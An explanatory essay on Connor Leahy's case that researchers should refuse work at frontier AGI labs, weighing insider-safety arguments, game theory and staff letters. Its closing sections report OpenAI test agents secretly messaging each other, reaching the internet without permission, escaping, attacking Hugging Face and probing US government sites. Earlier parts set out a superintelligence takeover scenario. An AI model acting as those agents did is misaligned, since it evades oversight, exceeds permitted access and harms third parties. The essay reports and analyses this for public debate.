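# Connor Leahy's call for researchers to refuse work on AGI capabilities

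## Who is Connor Leahy, and what does he ask researchers to refuse?

Connor Leahy is a German-American AI researcher and entrepreneur. He helped build some of the first openly available large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and he now campaigns for a legal ban on superintelligence. Since March 2026 he has been US Director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies governments to prevent human extinction from AI. He thinks no private company should try to build AI as capable as people, and that researchers who took the danger seriously would not work at the companies that are trying.

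Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that is more competent than all of humanity at science, business, politics and war. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most powerful models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Capabilities work is research or engineering meant to make models more powerful, while safety work is research meant to make models do what people intend, or to detect when they do not. Because both definitions depend on purpose, a project intended as safety work can still make AI more powerful.

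Leahy's career began in 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, and at first withheld the full version. Leahy, then a student, set out to train a similar model from his dormitory room. In July 2020 he, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met on a chat server and wanted to make an open version of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. He left open source in March 2022 to co-found Conjecture, an AI safety company. Four years later he announced that Conjecture was closing and that he was joining ControlAI, which he had previously advised.

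### Why he thinks superintelligence could end humanity

His argument starts from how little anyone understands about modern AI models. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but they make an AI model by feeding huge amounts of data into a neural network, which consists of billions of numbers that the training process adjusts. Nobody can yet tell from those numbers why the model does what it does. The Peter McCormack Show's *AI is MUTATING* (2026) introduces him by describing this process as "growing" AI. ControlAI's *The Race to AGI* adds that the pace of progress depends on chips, electricity and data rather than scientific insight. A company with enough money can therefore make a more powerful model without learning how to control it.

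In *The Compendium* (2024), an introduction to AI risk for readers without a technical background, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues argue that once AI can do everything a person can do on a computer, it can also do AI research and help build its own successor. They therefore expect AGI to grow quickly into superintelligence. They fear that such a system would treat people with indifference rather than malice, much as people have driven many species extinct without hating them.

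In Everlast AI's German-language interview *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM* (2025), Leahy explains how people could lose control to a superintelligence. The interview is dated October 2025 but covers events of mid-2026. A superintelligence is software, so its owners or the system itself could copy it millions of times. The copies would outcompete people in the economy and then in war, and people would still need land, food and energy that the machines could put to other uses. He compares humanity to ants on the site of a future parking lot. In this scenario, people lose control well before anyone dies. Leahy thought this loss of control could come within 18 months, and he put the chance that it had already happened at roughly 10 to 20 percent.

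He does not explain how he derived those numbers. Wright (2026), in a chapter heading of *The Ideology Behind AI*, sums up another of Leahy's estimates as superintelligence being a worse bet than Russian roulette. Taken literally, that puts the risk above one in six. Leahy's argument depends mostly on the claims that AI would improve itself quickly and that it would be indifferent to people. He concedes that self-improvement might be slow, which would leave time to act. He defends the claim of indifference mostly by asking why a machine without emotions would care about people. A reader who expects training to instill some concern for people will find this defense inadequate.

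### What he has said about working at a lab

Leahy was most direct in *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, an interview that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published on 22 November 2024. He said he did not think that Anthropic "or any other private corporation should be building AGI. Period." He then limited this to the foreseeable future. He also said of staff at OpenAI and Anthropic that if you cared enough about the risk to want AGI not to exist, "you would leave, you would not work there."

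Strictly, Leahy's second remark describes why the opinions of people inside the labs don't sway him. He thinks those who share his view have left or never joined. But it's hard to hear the remark as neutral, since in the same passage he told anyone working with an organization that races toward AGI that they are creating the danger.

Leahy's two remarks are most naturally read as objecting to any job at a company racing to build AGI, not only to capabilities work, though he doesn't go through the kinds of job one by one. Neither remark makes an exception for safety staff, and "work there" covers the researcher who tests a model for deception as much as the engineer who trains the next one. The summary of *The Compendium* supports this reading, because Leahy and colleagues write there that the companies in the race have co-opted many of the efforts in AI safety and governance. He speaks of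 the people who work in tech with some warmth. In Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, an interview from mid-2026, he called tech workers "mostly normal people" who do not want their products to hurt children and do not know how to prevent it.

In these interviews and the summary of *The Compendium*, Leahy makes no formal appeal for researchers to quit, circulates no pledge, and sets no terms on which a person might stay. He comes closest to an outright demand in the Everlast AI interview, where he suggests asking Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company is building something that could wipe out all humans. If the answer is yes, Leahy says, Amodei should stop. For employees below the chief executive, the call to refuse is an inference from what Leahy thinks a sincere person would do.

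He also asks people to refuse only some kinds of AI work. He complained to Modern CTO that companies answer worries about superintelligence by pointing to AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and helps medical research. To him this is like accusing an opponent of nuclear weapons of being against electricity. When the Future of Life Institute interviewer asked whether nobody should ever build AGI, he answered that humanity should decide democratically, and that it would be close to evil for him to decide for everyone. He would presumably object to a lab making that decision too, even if its founders shared all his values.

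### What he asks people to do instead

At the end of the 2024 interview, Leahy told listeners not to drop everything and work full time on the threat of extinction, even though a threat that large makes people feel they must. He said that most of those who try will burn out, and that most of the work that matters is dull.

The dull work is mostly explaining things. Leahy told the Future of Life Institute audience about an acquaintance who emails his local legislators a weekly summary of AI news and has had three meetings as a result. Leahy would like two people in every US state to do the same. He also asks listeners to talk to friends, bring in unions and faith groups, and write down what future they want and what stands in its way. He says an hour or two a week is enough.

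This rests on Leahy's belief that politicians have little time to learn new things and have mostly not heard the argument about superintelligence. A former member of Congress told him of a handbook for new members that allotted 25 minutes in an average week to reading or learning anything new. Leahy told Modern CTO that more than 90 percent of the people he meets around Congress have never really heard about superintelligence, and that over 80 percent leave a half-hour meeting alarmed. These are his own estimates, about people who agreed to see him, and their alarm may not lead to a vote. Still, his explanation is more plausible than the claim that politicians have considered the argument and rejected it.

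The advice seems slightly at odds with his remark about lab staff. Leahy tells people with ordinary jobs to keep them and give the problem a few hours. He says anyone caught in the race should "stop, drop, and catch fire," meaning they should raise the alarm with the government, the United Nations and any newspaper that will listen. His example of someone in the race is again Amodei, who can walk into a president's office. He does not say whether a mid-level engineer should resign first or raise the alarm while still employed.

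### How refusal fits with a legal ban

Leahy doesn't expect individual refusal to end the race to build AGI. He said in 2024 that a company that drops out leaves AGI development to whoever cares least about the danger. A lab head who wanted to stop would have to tell the government that stopping alone would not work and ask it to stop everyone.

ControlAI is campaigning for a legal ban on building superintelligence. Leahy told Modern CTO that even attempting to build it should be a crime, just as it is a crime to try to build a nuclear bomb and fail. He said the law should also regulate the steps toward it, above all AI that develops better AI without human input. Countries would then agree to let one another check that nobody is cheating. He wants the ban to apply before a system exists because, as he told Everlast AI, pulling a superintelligence from the market achieves nothing if it is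 still running on a private server.

Leahy admits that nobody knows where to draw the line. ControlAI borrows a definition from an earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which he paraphrases as autonomous software that could threaten the existence of the US government. He compares the situation to driving in thick fog with a cliff somewhere ahead, where the sensible thing is to pull over. That is a fair argument for a broad law, but it is less helpful to a researcher who wants to refuse only the dangerous work, because nobody can tell that researcher which training run will cross the line. Declining to work for the company at all is therefore an easier rule to follow.

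On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the first American bill to propose such a ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines the forbidden systems in two ways. The first is AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to what most people in the field call AGI. The second is AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government, which is close to the definition ControlAI uses. Because of the first definition, the bill goes further than its title suggests, and as written it would forbid what Leahy said in 2024 no private company should build.

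The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Companies that break the prohibition would face a "corporate death penalty," and individuals up to 20 years in prison. In his office's announcement, Sanders gives a reason similar to Leahy's, objecting to leaving the future of humanity to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs."

Under such a law, a researcher who joined an attempt to build superintelligence would risk prison, so refusal would no longer be a matter of conscience. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Cappelletti also listed current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the bill's supporters, so it is possible to back a ban while working at a lab. Leahy's 2024 remark hardly allows for that combination.

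### His own part in building language models

An obvious objection to Leahy's asking others to refuse capabilities work is that he has done it himself. EleutherAI existed to reproduce a frontier lab's model and give it to everyone. In December 2020 the group released The Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, which Microsoft and other developers then used. It released GPT-J-6B, then the largest open model of the GPT-3 type, in June 2021, and a model more than three times its size in February 2022. None of this moved the frontier, since OpenAI had already built such a model, but it did make the technology available to many more people.

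Leahy's later views strengthen the charge. He told the Future of Life Institute in 2024 that Llama 3, an open model from Meta, had made AGI easier to build than Llama 2 had. By the same logic, GPT-J also brought AGI a little closer.

Conjecture is a milder case because its purpose was safety research, but it was still a business. *Conjecture*, a 2022 entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, lists among the company's investors the technology executives Nat Friedman and Patrick and John Collison, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX. Leahy has since recalled that during his time at an AI company, the one question clients always asked was how many workers they could fire if they bought the product.

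Leahy told Everlast AI that the change began in his teens. He wanted to cure diseases, decided that the quickest way was to automate science, and planned to build what people now call AGI. By about 20 he had realized that anything able to cure cancer would also be dangerous, but he thought the problem was decades off, around 2040. He stopped believing that after GPT-2. He says he copied it to understand it and make it safer, and came away convinced that controlling such systems would take the best scientists in the world perhaps fifty years. By his account, he founded Conjecture after finding that his open-source colleagues didn't care much about safety, then closed the company and turned to politics because billions went to the big companies and almost nothing to safety research.

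He does not say in this account that releasing the models was a mistake, but he comes close later in the interview, when he calls open release a Faustian bargain in which the public gets all of a technology's harms along with its benefits. Having once done the work does not make him wrong about it now, and he can argue from experience, since he spent about seven years trying to make powerful AI safer by working on it before giving up. But he says he gave up partly because he lacked money, which safety researchers at frontier labs have.

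## Why does he hold individuals responsible for the race?

People who fear AGI and build it anyway usually say in their defense that someone less careful would build it if they didn't. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said the theory there was that no rival would act as responsibly (Fortune, 2026). When the Future of Life Institute interviewer raised this defense in 2024, Leahy said the people who make it are "the exact people that are going to kill us."

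Leahy argues that a race consists of the people running in it. A researcher who says "I must build AGI before someone worse does" gives every rival a reason to say the same, and then they all keep going out of fear of each other. Leahy jokes that many people in the race think they are Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must push a boulder uphill forever, when they are actually the boulder.

Leahy grants that racing may be rational for each individual, given their incentives, but he doesn't accept that as an excuse. He calls such a person "an agent of Moloch." Moloch is a god in the Bible to whom parents sacrificed their children, and in discussions of AI risk the name stands for a system of incentives that leads everyone to a result nobody wants. In overfishing, for example, each captain catches as much as possible because the others will, and together they wipe out the fish, though none of them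 wanted to.

Leahy had made the point more bluntly a year earlier, in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), an interview with Spencer Greenberg. His answer to people who say their incentives force them to race was "you can just not do it." He admitted that it is hard for a large group to stop together, but said people have solved such problems before.

### Can a system be at fault and its engineers too?

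Leahy also says that most bad things have systemic causes, such as market forces or orders from above, and that truly evil individuals are rare. He cites his own country, Germany, where he says most people "are and were fine people" but bad systems led to bad outcomes. This seems to conflict with telling someone at a lab that "you are the bad guy."

Explaining why the race happens is compatible with saying what a person in it ought to do. In a police department where nearly everyone takes bribes, low pay and a corrupt chief may explain the bribery, and firing one officer would change little, but each officer still takes the money. How far the system excuses them depends on what would happen to them if they refused. A conscript who would be shot for disobeying has a much better excuse than an AI engineer with other job offers. Leahy told Everlast AI that researchers in Silicon Valley earn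 10 million euros a year making AI smarter. That is surely an exaggeration as a typical salary, but few of them would struggle to support themselves if they left.

His account of how the race began gives another reason to look at individuals. He told the Future of Life Institute that money alone can't explain the race, because building AGI made little business sense before the recent boom. In his telling, small companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI started it because their leaders believed AGI would create a utopia, and the big technology companies joined later. If that is right, particular people acting on their beliefs helped create the incentives that engineers now face.

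Leahy is less careful about how much blame each person deserves. He groups people who say they must race to AGI with anyone who works with an organization that says so. But a chief executive can change a company's plans in a way that a new engineer cannot. Someone who thinks the system is the main problem should care a lot about that difference.

### Who has the right to decide?

Leahy's second argument is that humanity should decide democratically whether to build AGI, but whoever builds it first makes that choice for everyone else. The argument would still apply if AGI turned out well. A profile published alongside the Everlast AI interview quotes him as saying in July 2026 that "individual private people at companies" should not make such decisions.

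Leahy told Clearer Thinking that if you believe your company's work has a 10 or 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity and you carry on, society should take away your keys, as it would a drunk driver's. Some lab staff hold beliefs like this. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (making AI pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. A person may accept that risk for themselves, but it's hard to see what would entitle them to accept it for everyone.

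AGI differs from the risks that companies routinely impose on the public without a vote, such as those from new drugs and aircraft. Regulators check those products first, and if one fails, there are still people around to withdraw it.

A harder problem for Leahy is that an elected government may want the race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause." A lab could reasonably say that a democracy has considered a pause and told it to continue. Leahy could answer that voters have never faced the question directly, and that American voters can't decide for the rest of the world. But by that second answer, Congress couldn't legitimately decide alone to build AGI either. So his argument requires some kind of international decision, which fits the treaty he wants alongside the ban.

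### What he thinks someone in the race should do

Leahy thinks that quietly leaving a lab is not enough. He told the Future of Life Institute that Amodei should raise the alarm, ask the government to stop everyone at once, found a political party, win over unions and start international talks.

Leahy insists that warnings about AI be stated plainly. He cites a Senate hearing as an example of what not to do. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted an old blog post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about superhuman AI threatening humanity's survival, and assumed that Altman had meant the threat to jobs. Leahy says Altman did not correct him, although the post was clearly about extinction.

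Lab leaders have since become much more direct. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Amodei had published an essay asking AI companies to slow the release of more powerful systems. Other executives made similar appeals that month, and according to Axios they wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. Leahy had said in 2024 that Amodei should do something close to this.

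The executives' call still falls short because they asked for a slowdown rather than a stop, and their companies kept building. OpenAI had paused parts of its development after its AI agents broke into another company's systems in August. But it released GPT-6 Astra three days before Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd." Martin warned in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026) reported that the industry was also divided over whether to coordinate one.

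### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Leahy says that if China builds AGI, everyone dies, and if the United States races too, everyone dies slightly sooner. For him, this makes the race to AGI different from a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe arms races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

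The table below illustrates his claim with invented numbers, since he gave none. Each score is the result for the United States, where 0 means life goes on without AGI and −100 means extinction. The extra point lost when both countries race stands for dying a little sooner.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0 | −100 |
| **US races** | −100 | −101 |

Racing is the worse choice in both columns. A government that believed these numbers would hold back even if it were certain China was racing, and would put all its effort into persuading China to stop.

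This is hard to reconcile with Leahy's earlier concession that racing may be rational for the people doing it. The likely explanation is that the table leaves out the money and status that racers enjoy before AGI arrives. Suppose these are worth 5 points. Racing then scores −95 if China holds back and −96 if China races. Racing is still a terrible choice if China holds back, but if China races, it narrowly beats the −100 for holding back, because everyone is doomed either way and the racer gains money and status first.

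Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side would want to stop if it could trust the other to stop. This probably describes Leahy's view better than the first table does, and it supports his remedy. Neither side would want to cheat on an agreement the other was keeping, as each would in a prisoner's dilemma, so the main task is to check that the other side has stopped.

Now suppose, again ignoring the money, that AGI would not always kill everyone, but would have a 20 percent chance of causing extinction if the United States built it without rushing and a 50 percent chance if China did. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first, and rushing adds 10 percentage points to either risk. The overall risk is then 45 percent, the average of 30 and 60 percent.

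| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0 | −50 |
| **US races** | −20 | −45 |

If China races, the United States now does better by racing too. Joining lowers the risk when the danger added by hurrying is smaller than your chance of winning multiplied by how much safer your AGI would be. Here that limit is half of 30, or 15 percentage points. If hurrying added 20 points instead of 10, the risk with both racing would be 55 percent, and holding back would be better again.

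In this second table, the United States would still rather hold back if China did, but that changes if winning is valuable enough. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 30 points to whoever builds it. If China holds back, the United States scores 4 by racing and 0 by holding back. If China races, it scores −34.5 by racing and −50 by holding back. Racing is now better for the United States whatever China does. If China makes the same calculation about its own AGI, both race and both expect to do worse than if neither had, which is a true prisoner's dilemma.

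So the dispute is a factual one about whether anyone can control an AGI built in a race, and whether one builder would do much better at it than another. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from early 2026, Amodei called misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability," but denied that it was inevitable or that theory alone showed it to be probable. He thought humanity's odds were good if it acted decisively and carefully.

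Leahy thinks nobody would control AGI, whether an American or a Chinese lab built it. He says Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued for racing China, made a good case that AGI is coming, but complains that he hardly explained how anyone would make it safe. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) similarly objects that people who argue for a national race assume, without saying so, that the country that builds AGI will control it.

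Lab staff's statements about their own work don't fully support either side. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent is far from certain death, so the first table is too stark for someone who shares his view. But he also said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, and Pachocki wrote that no lab has solved it well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In the second table, racing is the better choice only if your own lab is much safer than its rival, and a lab without a plan is in a poor position to assume that.

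Leahy also points to a danger that neither table includes. In the 1980s Ronald Reagan proposed a missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative. Critics feared that if the Soviet Union expected the shield to work, it would have a reason to attack before the shield was finished. Leahy thinks China could have a similar reason to attack if it believed the United States was about to build AGI and use it against the Chinese state. The danger would remain if AGI could be controlled, and might even be greater, because China would then have more to fear from an American victory.

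### "Someone else will take the job"

Someone who accepts all this might still think that refusing a job at a lab changes nothing, because the lab will hire someone else. Amodei made the strongest version of this argument, applied to companies. He wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He has since called for a slowdown, so he may no longer hold this view. Leahy accepts part of the argument, since he too expects a company that drops out to leave the race to whoever cares least.

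Other critics of the labs reply that skilled researchers are scarce. When a researcher refuses a job, the lab loses a tenth of that person's output if the next applicant would get 90 percent as much done, and all of it if there is no other qualified applicant. Leahy mentioned the huge salaries to complain about where talent goes, but they also suggest that the best people are hard to replace. The reply will weaken as AI does more of the research. According to Axios, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern."

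A second reply is that a lab can replace one researcher but would struggle to replace a thousand who refused together. This is closer to Leahy's position, though he describes a joint stop agreed by companies and governments, not a strike. Lab staff have shown that they can organize. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary, though they did not threaten to stop work. If a group that size stopped work, it could probably delay its employers considerably, but it would have no direct leverage over labs in China.

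The third reply is that taking part in something wrong can be wrong even if refusing would not prevent it. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic example in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he turns it down, it will go to someone who will pursue the work more enthusiastically. Williams thought that George should take the job if only consequences matter, but that judging only by consequences leaves out something important about George's responsibility for what he himself does.

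Leahy's "you can just not do it" suggests the same idea, but he doesn't develop it. The idea can't support his whole case, because he wants to prevent extinction and George's refusal speeds up the weapons program. A researcher who believes the next applicant would be more reckless may therefore conclude that taking the job is the responsible choice.

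## Do safety-minded people make the labs safer from inside?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, faced a choice much like George's. In November 2025, after about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, he left for Anthropic. In an essay about the move, he estimated a double-digit percent chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future, and said Anthropic could play an important part in that.

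The insider argument is that safety-minded people do more good working inside a frontier lab than outside it. Carlsmith's version is one of the strongest because he concedes most of the critics' points.

### Why Carlsmith went to Anthropic

Carlsmith went to Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its AI model, Claude, should behave. He thinks this work will matter more as models gain influence, and that his background suits it. He admits the work may not address the main danger, since most of the risk may come from AI that disobeys such a document.

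Carlsmith argues more broadly that labs can do some useful things better than outsiders can. Their staff can study the most powerful models, publish evidence of dangerous behavior, and tell governments what to expect. A lab could also set an example in testing, back a law that slows everyone down, or use its models for safety research at the right moment. Carlsmith thinks these benefits outweigh the harm Anthropic does by speeding up the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks some people there could do more good than harm even if he is wrong about the company.

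He accepts that Anthropic may already employ too many of the field's safety researchers. He worries that his colleagues and his pay could distort his judgment, and that his presence could make people trust the company too much. When a reader urged him to refuse shares in Anthropic, he said he would take them for now, partly to give money away and partly for himself and his family. He also says nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that only the prospect of someone else building it could justify trying.

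Carlsmith and Leahy both think no private company should be able to impose the risk from AGI on everyone, and Carlsmith supports a global halt if it takes the right form. But he thinks a halt would mostly provide time, which someone would have to use to learn how to make AI safe. He wasn't certain that Anthropic was the best place to do that work, and said he would leave if he decided that joining had been a mistake.

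### Would people who cared have left?

Leahy compares lab staff to oil executives. He told the Future of Life Institute that he would learn nothing if the head of a big oil company told him climate change was not a serious problem, because someone who thought otherwise would not have the job.

This selection effect can be large. Suppose AI researchers are evenly split over whether to stop building AGI, and the labs employ 2 percent of those who want to stop and 18 percent of those who don't. Nine out of ten researchers at the labs would then want to continue, and a politician who consulted only them would think nearly everyone in the field wanted to continue.

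But Leahy goes too far when he tells his imaginary executive, "Your opinion is invalid." Even if a biased sample makes the majority's confidence weak evidence, it doesn't show that they are wrong. They may still have good arguments that an outsider can check.

The same effect makes warnings from inside the labs more credible. Carlsmith's fears should count for more because he works at Anthropic, just as an oil executive who calls climate change an emergency is more persuasive than an activist who does. Leahy's position also reflects selection, since people who expect AGI to go well rarely campaign to ban it.

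Carlsmith's case counts against Leahy's claim that people who cared enough would leave. If Leahy answered that Carlsmith doesn't care enough, and accepted only leaving as proof of caring, his claim would be true by definition and we would learn nothing from it about the people who stay.

Carlsmith is not the only worried person at the labs. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that lab employees signed in July 2026, warns of "a real risk" that AI progress will outrun our ability to understand or control it. akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, copied the list of signatories on 28 July and counted 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The labs clearly still employ people who worry about this risk. They may still have lost most of those who want to stop, because the letter asks only for the means to slow down, which someone who hopes to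 build AGI can also support.

### The founders who promised a safe AGI

Leahy's next answer is that the labs' founders already tried the insider argument on a larger scale. *The Compendium* divides the people building AGI into five groups:

- Utopists believe AGI will create a wonderful world if the right people build it first.
- Big technology companies want power.
- Accelerationists think new technology is always good.
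- Zealots want AI to replace humanity.
- Opportunists follow the money.

Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that the utopists include Amodei, many people at OpenAI, and effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The utopists he blames for starting the race soon came to depend on larger companies, with Anthropic relying on Amazon, DeepMind on Google, and OpenAI on Microsoft. Leahy thinks these backers are more dangerous than the founders because they care more about power than about any vision of the future.

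This history is a good reason to distrust anyone who wants to start another lab to make AGI safe. It is a weaker argument against Carlsmith, who joined an existing company and so did not add a competitor. But it does cast doubt on his view that the world is better off with Anthropic in it. He says he feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without the company, though he concedes that one must also imagine what its staff would be doing instead. The comparison also depends on how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without a third serious rival, which nobody knows.

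### Allies who want different things

Leahy also thinks the insider argument obscures a conflict within AI safety groups. He describes officials in Washington who hear from these groups that AI could kill everyone, ask whether to ban it, and are baffled when the answer is no. He says the groups contain people who want to stop AGI and people who would be happy to build it themselves, and that each side mistakes the other for an ally. He wants to "drive a wedge" between them so that each can decide whom to work with.

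Leahy and his Conjecture co-founder Gabe Alfour had made a harsher version of this complaint in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They wrote that many people in AI safety privately thought all progress toward AGI should stop, but publicly backed milder policies to keep their influence. They called this lying, even if every sentence was true, because the speaker could predict that listeners would form a false belief. Their main example was the "responsible scaling policy," in which a lab promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. They complained that Amodei used Anthropic's policy to make a moratorium look extreme.

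Readers objected that someone can campaign for a $15 minimum wage while preferring $20, and that this is dishonest only if they hide the preference. One asked whether most safety staff at the labs thought AGI progress should stop. If they didn't, Leahy and Alfour had mistaken disagreement for deceit. These objections are fair, but a person who thinks their employer might kill everyone has a much stronger duty to correct a false impression than a minimum-wage campaigner does.

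In this essay, Leahy and Alfour hoped that members of the labs' safety teams would say publicly that a sane world would stop, which could only happen if some people on those teams believed it. Carlsmith later came close to doing this. He has been honest about the conflict, but he still works for a company that he suspects should push harder for regulation.

### What if safety research speeds up the race?

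In a talk at MIT, Leahy argued that interpretability research, the study of what happens inside an AI model, may be dangerous by default. Remmelt Ellen (2024) warns in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* that the methods lab researchers use to inspect and align a model can also help engineers turn it into a better product.

Whether this makes the work a mistake depends on how much risk it removes and how much speed it adds. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a lab with 2,000 technical staff brings AGI six months closer, or about two hours per person. Suppose also that each lost month raises the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points, because it leaves less time for safety research or a treaty, and that the lab has 200 safety researchers who each add a tenth as much speed as the average employee.

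| | AGI comes sooner by | Extinction risk rises by |
|---|---|---|
| One average employee | 2 hours | 0.0006 points |
| 200 safety researchers | 2 days | 0.012 points |
| 200 safety researchers, plus 100 engineers they attract | 11 days | 0.072 points |

The safety team is worth having if its research lowers the risk by more than the figure in the last column. A reduction of 0.05 points easily makes up for the speed the team adds directly. But if the team's good reputation also draws 100 extra engineers into the industry, the team does more harm than good. In this example, the indirect effect is five times the direct one and much harder to measure.

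Leahy would choose different numbers. If a ban is achievable, an extra month might be worth a percentage point, and the team would have to lower the risk by 0.36 points. If controlling such systems takes the fifty years he expects, a few years of work at a lab would achieve little. Carlsmith is more hopeful about the research and doesn't want to rely on a ban.

Replaceability matters less to this calculation than people often assume. If the lab would otherwise hire someone similar, the good and the harm a researcher does shrink by the same proportion, so whichever was larger remains larger. The answer changes only if the replacement would behave differently.

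### Which jobs, if any?

Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, tells people not to do capabilities work for Anthropic, even if they think it is the most responsible lab, because he believes its part in the race makes extinction more likely and sooner. He has no strong objection to alignment work there. This distinction makes sense in the example above, since a safety researcher produces safety research and adds little speed, while a capabilities researcher adds ten times as much speed.

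Ellen thinks even safety researchers should stay away from the labs, because a company under commercial pressure can reassign or fire them, and a visible safety team helps it recruit idealists and lobby politicians. Ellen wants career advisers and others in AI safety to act together and stop endorsing lab jobs, so that the refusal is public and collective. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, replied that a lab job, even one outside safety, can be the best step for some of its readers. It had removed one of the job listings that Ellen complained about, but kept most of the others.

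Another reader argued for taking capabilities jobs. Colleagues can dismiss a safety researcher's warnings as part of the job, but they may listen to a worried capabilities engineer, who may also learn of dangerous projects sooner. That is plausible, but an engineer who spends most of the week making models more powerful would need a lot of influence to offset that work.

Others stay and speak out. Under Carlsmith's agreement with Anthropic, the company must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can otherwise write freely if he speaks only for himself. He says losing that freedom in practice would be a strong reason to leave. Evan Hubinger has publicly backed a colleague who quit. Many others are more cautious. Of the 1,134 people on akrolsmir's copy of the July list, 267 signed anonymously, although their own chief executives were soon saying similar things.

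### Have staff changed what the labs do?

OpenAI's partial pause in 2026 is the most striking recent case of a lab holding back. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what this meant. They repaired the affected system and restarted the tests, and the agents attacked Hugging Face within days.

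In August OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its newest models meant for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes this to the attack and to early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had committed in its safety framework to pause if a model reached that level. OpenAI also told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face.

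The most likely explanation is that the attack made the problem urgent and the written rule made it hard for OpenAI to carry on as before. OpenAI doesn't mention pressure from staff in either August statement. But someone inside the company had to write that rule, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) dates most of the document to 2023. This is the best evidence here for the insider argument, because a rule from three years earlier seems to have helped slow a leading lab. The new safeguards also require a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much as the activity being monitored.

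They were not enough. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reported another pause in September after agents got out again. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. The agents' behavior again seems to have forced the company to pause.

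It is harder to say who caused the industry's calls for a slowdown. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew enormous attention. Within days, the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace, in the space of nine hours one Saturday, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, observed that earlier researchers had quit with similar warnings, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed. If the resignation did move the executives, both the people who left and the people who stayed deserve some credit.

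But the executives were already moving that way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman saying in July that he had discussed with the White House the need to slow down, and reports his claim that OpenAI helped shape the wording of the employees' letter. OpenAI's chief scientist also signed it. The letter was therefore not simply a staff revolt against management, and Coxon may have affected the timing of the September statements more than their content.

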